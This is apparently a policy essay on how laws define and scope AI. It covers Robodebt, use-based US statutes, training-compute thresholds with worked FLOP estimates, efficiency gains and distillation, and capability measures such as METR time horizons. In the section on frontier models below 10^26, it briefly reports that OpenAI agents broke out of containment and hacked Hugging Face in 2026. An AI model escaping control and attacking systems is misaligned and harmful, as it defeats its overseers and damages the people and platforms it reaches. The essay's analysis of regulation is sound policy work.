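Robodebt, an Australian government scheme, did far more damage with even simpler mathematics. From 2015 it tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits, relying heavily on what APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) calls "income averaging". Entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual figures. The scheme divided the annual income evenly across the year and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

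Suppose a benefit of \$600 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above \$100. A worker earns \$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly receives the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights. The worker's income for the year is \$26,000, an average of \$1,000 a fortnight. Someone who earned \$1,000 every fortnight would be entitled to only \$150, so a calculation based on the average would show an overpayment of \$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, a total debt of \$5,850 that the worker does not owe.

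The method works only for people with steady earnings. According to an article in The Conversation by someone who wrote an expert report on the scheme, the method was unlikely to be accurate for people who didn't work standard full-time hours. Students fared particularly badly because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

According to Mortgage Business, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme raised A\$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The government recovered more than A\$750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reported. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A\$1.2 billion settlement the following year. A royal commission later called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (JURIST, *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals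 for prosecution*, 2023).

This kind of averaging is a prediction in the engineers' sense, because the real fortnightly incomes were unknown. But officials wrote the rule themselves, so the EU's definition of AI would probably exclude it. A welfare law that used that definition would not cover one of the best-documented cases of harm by automated calculation.

Australia didn't need an AI law to stop Robodebt. Ordinary law already made the debts unlawful, and the royal commission heard that officials had ignored advice about this. Robodebt is good evidence that a law on automated decisions should apply regardless of how sophisticated the calculation is, but weaker evidence that such a law would have prevented the harm, since the officials might have ignored that law too.

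### Laws that select by use

Several US laws aimed at unfair decisions pay little attention to technique and select systems mainly by what people use them for.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers tools that score, classify or recommend candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers that use these tools must commission an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The law applies only to tools derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence", which includes regressions. It lists spreadsheets and calculators as examples of excluded tools, but it excludes only tools that neither support decisions nor materially affect people.

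The city's rules for applying the law then narrowed it in two ways. The law covers a tool only if a computer chose at least some of the inputs or their weights, which excludes a scorecard that a manager writes by hand. It also applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because an employer can conclude that the law doesn't apply if it considers its tool a minor factor in its decisions, and outsiders can't check. A law that selects systems by their use depends less on the technique behind them but heavily on facts inside the company.

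Colorado has moved further from defining AI. On May 14, 2026, its governor signed a law replacing the state's 2024 AI Act (Mayer Brown, *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect in January 2027. It regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output that helps someone make a decision about an individual. That output can be a prediction or a score, and the technology doesn't have to infer or learn anything to be covered.

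Colorado's new law imposes duties only if the output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects its outcome, and only if the decision concerns education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits. Companies must tell people that they use such technology. After an adverse decision, they must explain the technology's role within 30 days, let the person correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review. Scace (2026) notes in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that the 2024 law required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, whereas the new one mainly requires notice.

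The statute excludes calculators outright, but it excludes spreadsheets only if they require human analysis and don't use machine learning or language models. A landlord's spreadsheet that automatically rejects every applicant below a certain income requires no human analysis, so the exclusion doesn't apply.

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decisions, and the main duties under them also begin in January 2027. The rules cover technology that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making about finance, housing, education, work or health care. They exclude calculators and spreadsheets unless these replace human decision-making.

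| Law | Uses covered | Role the output must play | Spreadsheets and calculators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | hiring and promotion | sole or heaviest factor, or overrules others | out if they don't support decisions or materially affect people |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | seven domains | more than trivial, and affects the outcome | calculators out; spreadsheets out if they need human analysis and use no machine learning |
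| California's rules | finance, housing, education, work, health care | replaces human decision-making | out unless they replace human decision-making |

Colorado's law and California's rules differ mainly in the role a model's output must play in a decision. Suppose a loan officer reads an applicant's file along with a logistic-regression score and has the authority to ignore the score. Colorado's law covers the bank's use of the score if it affects the outcome, but California's rules don't, because a human makes the decision. A bank can't avoid either law by simplifying its model, but it could avoid California's by having a person make the decision. If that person really reviews the file, the applicant benefits in a way they wouldn't from a change of technique.

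A list of uses can also leave gaps, however simple or complex the model is. Colorado's seven domains don't include criminal justice, so the law wouldn't apply to a judge's use of COMPAS. Public benefits are on the list, but an agency running something like Robodebt could argue that the system falls under the exemption for fraud prevention. The law also defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado", which might not include the agency.

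### Catastrophic risk and the credit scorer

Colorado's law covers the five test systems almost in reverse order of their power. It covers the credit scorer but excludes the shop's sales forecast and the weather network, because they make no decisions about individuals. It covers the two language models only when someone uses them in a covered decision, and it exempts general chatbots whose terms forbid that use. This result is sensible for a law about fair treatment.

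Covering simple prediction models would be a very bad result for a law about catastrophes. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains that frontier AI laws aim to prevent mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. Rules on discrimination and misuse of data apply to how people use a system, not how they build it.

Robodebt's unlawful debts came to more than a billion Australian dollars, but they would not count as damage under California's SB 53. The law counts damage only if it arises from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a frontier model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and Robodebt's total came from hundreds of thousands of separate demands. Notice and a working appeal, which would be useless against an engineered pandemic, could have corrected each demand, and the government eventually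 reduced the debts to zero.

Advocates of a broad definition allow for this distinction. Renda and Engler argue that simple systems create risks comparable to those of complex ones. This is true of unfair loan refusals but not of help with weapons, so their argument gives no reason to put catastrophic-risk duties on a credit-scoring model. O'Shaughnessy advises regulators to start with a broad scope and narrow it where enforcement requires it or where a law targets harms that only specific complex algorithms introduce.

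## Thresholds based on training compute

A law meant to prevent AI catastrophes needs a test that covers frontier models but not a bank's credit-scoring model. Since 2023, legislators have mostly used a threshold on training compute, together with a requirement that the model be able to do many different tasks.

Training compute is a number, so it is harder to dispute than whether a regression "infers". Developers also know it early, because they have to reserve thousands of chips for weeks or months and so plan the size of a large training run before it starts. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and California's SB 53 applies to developers that have only begun training. Both laws can therefore apply before there is a finished model whose capabilities can be tested.

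The other reason was that models trained with more compute had tended to be more capable. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late-2024 defence of these thresholds, observes that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

Under Schuett's six requirements, a compute threshold has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses to the OECD wording. It is precise and easy to apply, at least for the developer, but not flexible, because the amount of computation needed for a given capability keeps changing.

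### Estimating training compute

A common rule of thumb for language models is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the training compute in FLOP, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. When the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which brings the total to six operations per parameter per token.

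For a model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives

$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 4.5 \times 10^{25}$$

That is above the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ and below California's $10^{26}$. To cross California's threshold, the developer would have to train the same model on more than 33 trillion tokens.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and $N$ then counts only the parameters in use. If the model in the example used 50 billion parameters per token, its training would take $4.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is below both thresholds.

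Outsiders often don't know $N$ or $D$, so they estimate the total from the hardware. Suppose a company trains a model for 100 days on 25,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations a second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. The total is about $8.6 \times 10^{25}$, which is below California's threshold. But the same chips can do about twice as many operations a second on numbers in a shorter, less precise format. An outsider who wrongly assumes that the company used the shorter format will get an estimate of about $1.7 \times 10^{26}$, which is above the threshold.

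### The thresholds in the EU and the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first to use $10^{26}$ as a threshold for reporting to the government. The Center for Data Innovation says that no model on the market had crossed it at the time, and sees no strong technical basis for the figure. The order also set a threshold of $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, on the theory that a specialised model could be dangerous at a much smaller size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators have kept the $10^{26}$ threshold.

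| Rule | Operations | Other condition | Result of crossing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models, July 2025 | more than $10^{23}$ | can generate language, or images or video from text | the Commission generally treats the model as general-purpose |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | more than $10^{25}$ | general-purpose model | presumption of "systemic risk" |
| California, SB 53 | more than $10^{26}$ | foundation model | "frontier model" |
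| New York, RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | more than $10^{26}$ | foundation model | "frontier model" |
| Illinois, SB 315 | more than $10^{26}$ | foundation model | "frontier model" |
| FRONTIER Act, federal bill of July 2026 | more than $10^{26}$ | foundation model | "frontier model" |

The EU's two thresholds correspond to different duties. Developers of general-purpose models mainly have to document them and have a copyright policy. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also test it for dangers, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A model above the higher threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

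The American texts resemble one another because legislators copied California's. New York's RAISE Act originally also required that the computation cost at least \$100 million, and it covered models distilled from a frontier model. The amendments removed both provisions. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

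Each rule's other condition matters as much as its compute threshold. SB 53, whose definitions the legal website CounselStack reproduces, defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The weather network doesn't meet that definition, however much computation its developer uses. The EU's guideline also excludes the network because it generates neither language nor pictures from text.

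The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) can safely use the federal version of the OECD wording because it has two such filters. The flat-price regression fits that definition, but it can only do one task, and its training compute is about 20 orders of magnitude below the threshold.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers rarely release a language model straight after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of its training. They fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, and they use reinforcement learning to reward good results. SB 53 counts the computation for all these stages, and for any "other material modifications", toward its threshold. A model with $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations of pretraining and $3 \times 10^{25}$ of reinforcement learning therefore crosses the threshold, although neither stage would do so alone.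 The FRONTIER Act has almost the same rule.

Thresholds should count the later stages of training as well as pretraining, because reinforcement learning can add a great deal of capability. Data on pretraining loss show this. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss measures how well a model compresses text after pretraining, so reinforcement learning does not affect it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3, a model with much more reinforcement learning, but scored 137 to o3's 149. These comparisons are imperfect, because loss is not the same as compute and the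 index scores come from different test settings.

Adding the stages together makes it harder to say who trained the model. Suppose a startup downloads a model trained with $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations and fine-tunes it with another $10^{22}$. The result is a frontier model under SB 53, because the count includes the original run. But the startup is probably not a "frontier developer", since the law requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. The FRONTIER Act's definition omits those words and depends on whether an entity trained a frontier model using that much computing power, so it is slightly less clear that the startup falls outside it.

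Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the downloaded model, that threshold would be $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations, or 4,000 times what the startup used.

### The number of models above the threshold

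In the dataset of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the first model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

Epoch AI first projects the size of the largest training run from spending, chip prices and the length of training runs. It then assumes that the sizes of other models, relative to the largest, will be distributed much as they have been since 2010. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, or about 2,000-fold over five years, so a model that just crosses $10^{26}$ at the end of that period would be tiny compared with the largest models of the time.

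| Scenario | Models above $10^{26}$ by 2027 | By 2030 | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 | \$30 billion |
| Median | about 30 | 235 | \$200 billion |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 | \$1 trillion |

A law could cover more models than this, because Epoch AI includes only models it considers notable and counts a model and its later fine-tuned variants as one. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) similarly forecast between 103 and 306 models above the EU's $10^{25}$ threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above $10^{26}$.

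The Center for Data Innovation objects that legislators drew the line to capture a handful of systems. That objection is fair if the purpose is to watch the most advanced models at any given time. But a threshold that covers many models isn't too broad if all of them are dangerous. A model trained with $10^{26}$ operations in 2030 will probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2025. If the 2025 model could help someone build a weapon, the 2030 model probably can too, even if 200 others can do the same. Raising the threshold would be justified only if society had become better at defending itself, or if the original threshold had been too low.

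The cost of covering 200 models also depends on how many companies develop them, which Epoch AI doesn't project. The total would be lower if ten companies developed twenty models each than if 200 companies developed one each, because a company could reuse most of its safety procedures across its models.

Legislators could define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, so that it rises as developers train larger models. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would capture only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. However, developers usually keep the size of their training runs secret, so smaller companies might not know what the threshold is. A dangerous model could also fall outside the law because a competitor trained a much larger one.

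### Frontier models below $10^{26}$

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that many of its models fall below the American threshold. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan's post states that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Those models therefore did not count as "frontier models" under SB 53.

This comparison works only if Anthropic counts operations the way the law does, which it seems to. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. The figure covers only "most" of the models, however. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute, replied to the post that the strongest ones, Claude Mythos and Fable, may well have used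 more than $10^{26}$ operations. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer. But SB 53 defines reportable incidents in terms of frontier models, so an incident with one of the smaller models wouldn't be reportable.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that outsiders generally overestimate how much computation the company uses, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Nesov, for example, had put the initial training of some Claude Opus models at $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations in an 8-bit number format. After the disclosure, Nesov guessed that Anthropic had used about half as much hardware as first assumed and a 16-bit format, in which chips do about half as many operations a second. Together, these changes cut the estimate to a quarter, or about $7.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

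Projections like Epoch AI's also rest partly on public estimates, so the number of models above $10^{26}$ at the start of 2027 may be lower than 30. But Anthropic is only one developer, and McCandlish believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so other laboratories' models may not be as far below the estimates.

McCandlish also blames the compute threshold for a gap in SB 53's coverage. In 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. A lower compute threshold might not have changed this. Under SB 53, loss of control of a frontier model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a hack of a software platform normally causes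 neither. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement, which would do more to cover such incidents than changing the compute threshold.

### Efficiency gains and a fixed threshold

Anthropic could train frontier models with so little compute because training methods have improved quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests of AI into one scale to compare models that never took the same tests. It uses this scale to estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about six each year.

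If a capability takes $C_0$ operations today, then after $t$ years at this rate it takes

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{6^t}$$

| Years from now | Operations for a capability that takes $10^{26}$ today |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | $10^{26}$ |
| 1 | $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 2 | $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 3 | $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ |
| 4 | $7.7 \times 10^{22}$ |

If a model just crosses the American threshold of $10^{26}$ operations today, an equally capable model trained about 15 months from now would fall below the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$. In less than four years, such a model would need less than $10^{23}$, the level above which the EU's guideline suggests that a model is general-purpose. A developer that stays just under $10^{26}$ for two years could reach a capability that would take $3.6 \times 10^{27}$ operations today.

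The factor of six is uncertain, and nobody knows how long efficiency will keep improving at that rate. The estimate relies on public figures for training compute, which Anthropic says are too high for Claude models. If outsiders have overestimated the compute for recent models more than for older ones, efficiency has improved even faster than Ho and colleagues calculated. In an older forecast, the think tank CNAS predicted that the cost of training a model to a given capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware. At sixfold a year, improved methods alone would reduce the computation needed by a factor of almost 7,800 over the same period.

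An average rate also hides differences between developers. Two companies that each use $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations in the same month may produce very different models if one has better methods. A compute threshold treats them alike, so the less efficient company will cross it with a less capable model.

The AI Act lets the European Commission change the $10^{25}$ threshold to account for better algorithms and hardware. SB 53 requires an annual review of its threshold, but only California's legislature can change it.

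Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act would let a federal official "increase" the compute threshold, taking into account advances in efficiency, but not lower it. The official would have to consider every two years whether an increase is warranted. The bill's stated aim is to cover only the models that present catastrophic risk. As training becomes more efficient, models trained with less compute will come to present that risk, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a dangerous capability would fall 36-fold between reviews.

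The restriction has a political advantage, because small companies can be sure that a regulator won't extend the law to them. It also makes sense if dangerous capabilities lie well above today's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, but that is hard to believe after Anthropic's disclosure.

As training becomes more efficient, developers need less compute to build an equally dangerous model. The drawback of lowering the threshold to match is that it would eventually cover hundreds or thousands of models, many of them from universities and small companies. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than $10^{23}$ operations in training.

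### Distillation and computation spent on answers

A developer that already has access to a strong model can save far more than a factor of six. One example is the small language model among the test systems, which is the "student" of a stronger "teacher" in a process called distillation. Suppose the student has 10 billion parameters and trains on 1 trillion tokens that the teacher wrote. Its training takes

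$$6 \times 10^{10} \times 10^{12} = 6 \times 10^{22}$$

operations, which is below every threshold in the EU and the United States. The student won't match its teacher at everything, but it can be much better than a model of the same size that learned from ordinary text.

Generating the student's training data with the teacher also takes compute. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, because the teacher's parameters are not adjusted afterwards. A teacher with 500 billion parameters would therefore need $10^{24}$ operations to generate 1 trillion tokens, about 17 times as many as the student's own training. Under Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, training compute includes the generation of synthetic data, which could bring the student's total to about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$. That is above the EU's guideline for general-purpose models but only about a tenth of the threshold for systemic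 risk.

SB 53 mentions neither synthetic data nor distillation. A lawyer could argue that distillation is a "material modification" of the teacher model, so the teacher's training compute also counts. But the student model is usually a new model with its own parameters, and distillation doesn't change the teacher. The argument would be even weaker in New York, because a court could infer from the amendments that legislators removed distilled models on purpose.

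ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the best Chinese models are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if their developers couldn't learn from the Americans. Distillation accounts for at most this difference of about seven months, since the estimate also includes borrowed training methods, leaked ideas and other ways of catching up.

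Training compute also leaves out the computation that a model uses after release. A 500-billion-parameter model needs about $10^{15}$ operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If the same model works as an agent on a hard task and processes 100 million tokens, it needs about $10^{20}$ operations, 100,000 times as many. The longer run may achieve a result that the shorter one could not, but the model's training compute is the same in both cases.

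The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit on an agent's computation changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. The institute's earlier results suggested that tests with modest limits understate what models can do in cybersecurity.

Legislators can't easily add the computation a model uses to answer questions to the training total. Users decide how much of it to use after the developer has finished training, whereas the main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers know the total in advance. A law could separately limit how much computation one user may buy for one task, but that would regulate the use of a model rather than identify which models are powerful.

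### The test systems under compute thresholds

With some plausible sizes for the five test systems, the thresholds sort them like this:

| System | Training compute in the example | EU | Laws with $10^{26}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shop's sales forecast | about 100 operations | out | out |
| Credit scorer | about $10^9$ | out | out |
| Weather network | $10^{24}$ | out, because it isn't general | out |
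| Small language model | $6 \times 10^{22}$, or $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ with the teacher's work | general-purpose only if the teacher's work counts | out |
| Frontier model | $4.5 \times 10^{25}$ | presumed to pose systemic risk | out |

Both approaches exclude the first three systems without any argument about what "predictions" or "infers" means, which no version of the OECD wording could do. The requirement of generality excludes the weather network. The small language model shows the thresholds' main weakness, because its ability comes from someone else's training run. The frontier model falls outside the American laws only because of the amount of training compute chosen for it here, and one trained with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations would be covered by all the laws discussed here.

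### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept that compute is a crude measure of danger and propose using it only to decide which models to examine. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators use compute to find models that may be risky, then rely on tests and risk assessments to decide what precautions a developer must take. It also recommends updating the thresholds and combining them with other measures over time.

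Transformer defends this arrangement mainly on cost. Without a first filter, a law against dangerous capabilities would have to require testing every new model. If a full set of tests cost \$200,000, testing the 324 models above $10^{23}$ that Epoch AI knew of in 2025 would cost about \$65 million, nearly all of it spent on models that nobody suspected of being dangerous. Large companies could afford the tests more easily than startups. Because training compute is expensive, a compute threshold puts the burden on developers that can pay. Transformer considers the number of users a worse filter because it is a weaker indicator of a model's abilities and regulators can measure it only after release.

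This is a strong argument for having a compute threshold, but not for setting it high. If the threshold covers a harmless model, the developer has to run a round of tests, but if it misses a dangerous one, nobody has to test that model. As a first filter, the threshold should therefore be low enough to include some harmless models, and $10^{26}$ is no longer reliably low enough. Transformer assumed in 2024 that dangerous capabilities would appear first in the models with the most compute, and Anthropic's 2026 models make that assumption less safe.

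Anthropic has drawn the same conclusion. The company called the $10^{26}$ threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended $10^{25}$ for large developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more Claude models and to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, opposes the lower threshold of $10^{25}$. In October, a draft federal bill by Anthropic with that threshold was circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported his warning that it would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley. In late November, Sacks added that $10^{25}$ was about 100 times below the leading models, which EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts at roughly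 $10^{27}$. Anthropic's disclosure came four days later. Most of the year's Claude models are within a factor of ten of the $10^{25}$ threshold.

Sacks's argument about startups is stronger. Suppose a chip does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second and rents for \$2 an hour. A training run of $10^{25}$ operations then takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs \$14 million, compared with \$140 million for $10^{26}$. A well-funded startup can afford the smaller run, and many more will be able to as chip prices fall. Anthropic's recommendation would exempt them by applying only to large developers, which adds a test of size to the test of compute.

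A lower threshold would also be harder to enforce. Transformer argues that nobody would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. A company that spends \$14 million has less to lose, and the errors in public estimates show that outsiders can't reliably check what a developer reports. Regulators would need access to the developer's records of how many chips it used and for how long.

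For powerful models that fall below the compute threshold, Transformer points to versions of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, that also covered models similar in capability to those above it. This would include distilled or unusually efficient models. Transformer concedes that the clause is "a bit of a fudge". The clause also makes the threshold somewhat less useful as a first filter, because a developer can't know whether its model is similar enough without testing it.

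## Thresholds based on measured capability

Some versions of SB 1047 covered models similar in capability to those above the compute threshold. A law could go further and base its threshold on capability alone. Legislators who fear AI-designed weapons care about what a model can do, and training compute is only a proxy for that. A capability threshold would treat a cheap distilled model and an expensive one alike if both could do the same things, and dangerous models would not fall below it as training became more efficient.

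A capability threshold can take three forms. A relative threshold compares a model with the most advanced ones. A general threshold sets a minimum score on a broad measure of ability. A dangerous-capability threshold is based on one specific ability, such as guiding an amateur through producing a biological weapon.

### The relative line in the EU's AI Act

The EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations is a proxy for capability relative to the most advanced models. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Crossing the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities.

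The presumption can be wrong in either direction, and the Act provides for both. An inefficient developer might spend $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations on a model that scores far below the best ones. When it notifies the Commission that the model has crossed the threshold, it can submit those scores and argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that used less than $10^{25}$ operations, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this:

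- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or related figures such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks (standardised tests for AI) and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use
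- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access
- the number of registered end users

Only the criterion on benchmarks and evaluations measures capability directly. Parameters, data and compute describe what went into the model, and the last two criteria describe how many people use it. Still, the Commission could designate a small distilled model that matched the best models on benchmarks, even if its training took little computation.

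The definition doesn't specify how close to the frontier a model must be. Read strictly, "match or exceed" excludes a model that is slightly worse than the best. A model's status also depends on its competitors. A model that is among the most advanced in January may have fallen well behind by December, although its capabilities haven't changed.

The best argument for a relative line is that nobody yet knows what the newest models can do, so unfamiliar dangers will probably appear in them first. As quoted in thezvi's *RTFB*, an older model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put an AI system in its "high-concern" tier if the system had "at least one capability that could pose major security risks", or if its capabilities were "at or very near the frontier". The bill included frontier systems on the grounds that they pose threats people don't yet fully understand.

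This is a good reason to test and monitor the most advanced models, but a weaker reason to release a model from its duties once better models exist. If a year of use has shown that the model is harmless, the duties can end, but if it has shown that the model can help make weapons, the duties should remain even after a stronger competitor arrives. The model bill avoided this problem by joining its two conditions with "or".

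### Capability indices

A general line needs a scale on which to place very different models. Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks. It uses the statistical method of Ho and colleagues, who assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on how far the model's capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

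Here $s$ is the expected score, from 0 to 1, $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply scores rise with capability. Nobody can observe $C$, $D$ or $a$ directly, so a program searches for the values that best fit every model's known scores at once. This puts two models on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models share benchmarks with both. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed them by assigning capability scores of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (2025).

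On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an $a$ of 0.1, a model at 130 should score about 27% and a model at 150 about 73%, so the benchmark separates them well. But a model at 180 should score 98% and one at 190 should score 99%, so the benchmark hardly distinguishes them, and the index needs harder tests to place them.

A law could apply to every model that scores at least 150 on the index. This threshold would be precise, but it wouldn't correspond to any particular ability. A score of 150 means roughly "as good as GPT-5 on this collection of benchmarks", and a collection with more programming tests would favour models that program well. Adding a benchmark can also change the scores of existing models, so a model could cross the threshold without being modified. A legislature would have to specify one version of the index, and that version would slowly go out of date.

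### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a measure that is easier to interpret. It first records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, most of them in software. An AI agent then attempts each task several times. The agent usually succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline, which one can write as

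$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $k$ is how steeply the chance falls. At $t = h$ the chance is exactly 50%, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. It measures the length of the task for a human. The AI may take much less time.

In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. According to METR's statement, quoted in thezvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, the 95% confidence interval was 8.5 to 55 hours, and the result was near the upper end of what the tasks could measure. METR has since added harder tasks, and in November 2026 it reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

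A law that used this measure would also have to specify a success rate. With $h = 16$ hours and $k = 1$, the formula gives a horizon of 4 hours at 80% success and about 10 minutes at 99%. Commentators quoted lower figures for Mythos, under 4 hours and under 5 minutes. The same model could be far above or far below a one-hour threshold, depending on the success rate. Schuett raises a similar question about definitions that describe AI as a rational agent, asking how often a system must choose the best action to count as rational.

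A low success rate makes more sense for a law on catastrophic misuse than for a company deciding whether to rely on an AI employee, because an attacker can often try again after a failure. If each attempt on a target succeeds 30% of the time and attempts are independent, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. The researcher Gary Marcus objected that a 50% success rate sets the bar artificially low, which is a reasonable complaint in the company's case.

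### Tripwires for dangerous abilities

Neither an index score nor a time horizon shows whether a model can help make a weapon. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes naming such abilities directly. A "tripwire" is an ability that requires a developer to have particular safeguards in place, and to delay the model if it doesn't. Karnofsky offers six candidates:

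- advising a nonexpert on producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state programme to deploy far more damaging chemical or biological weapons
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective, for example in votes changed per dollar
- dramatically improving the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state programme
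- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software vulnerabilities
- automating research and development on AI itself, or dramatically accelerating it

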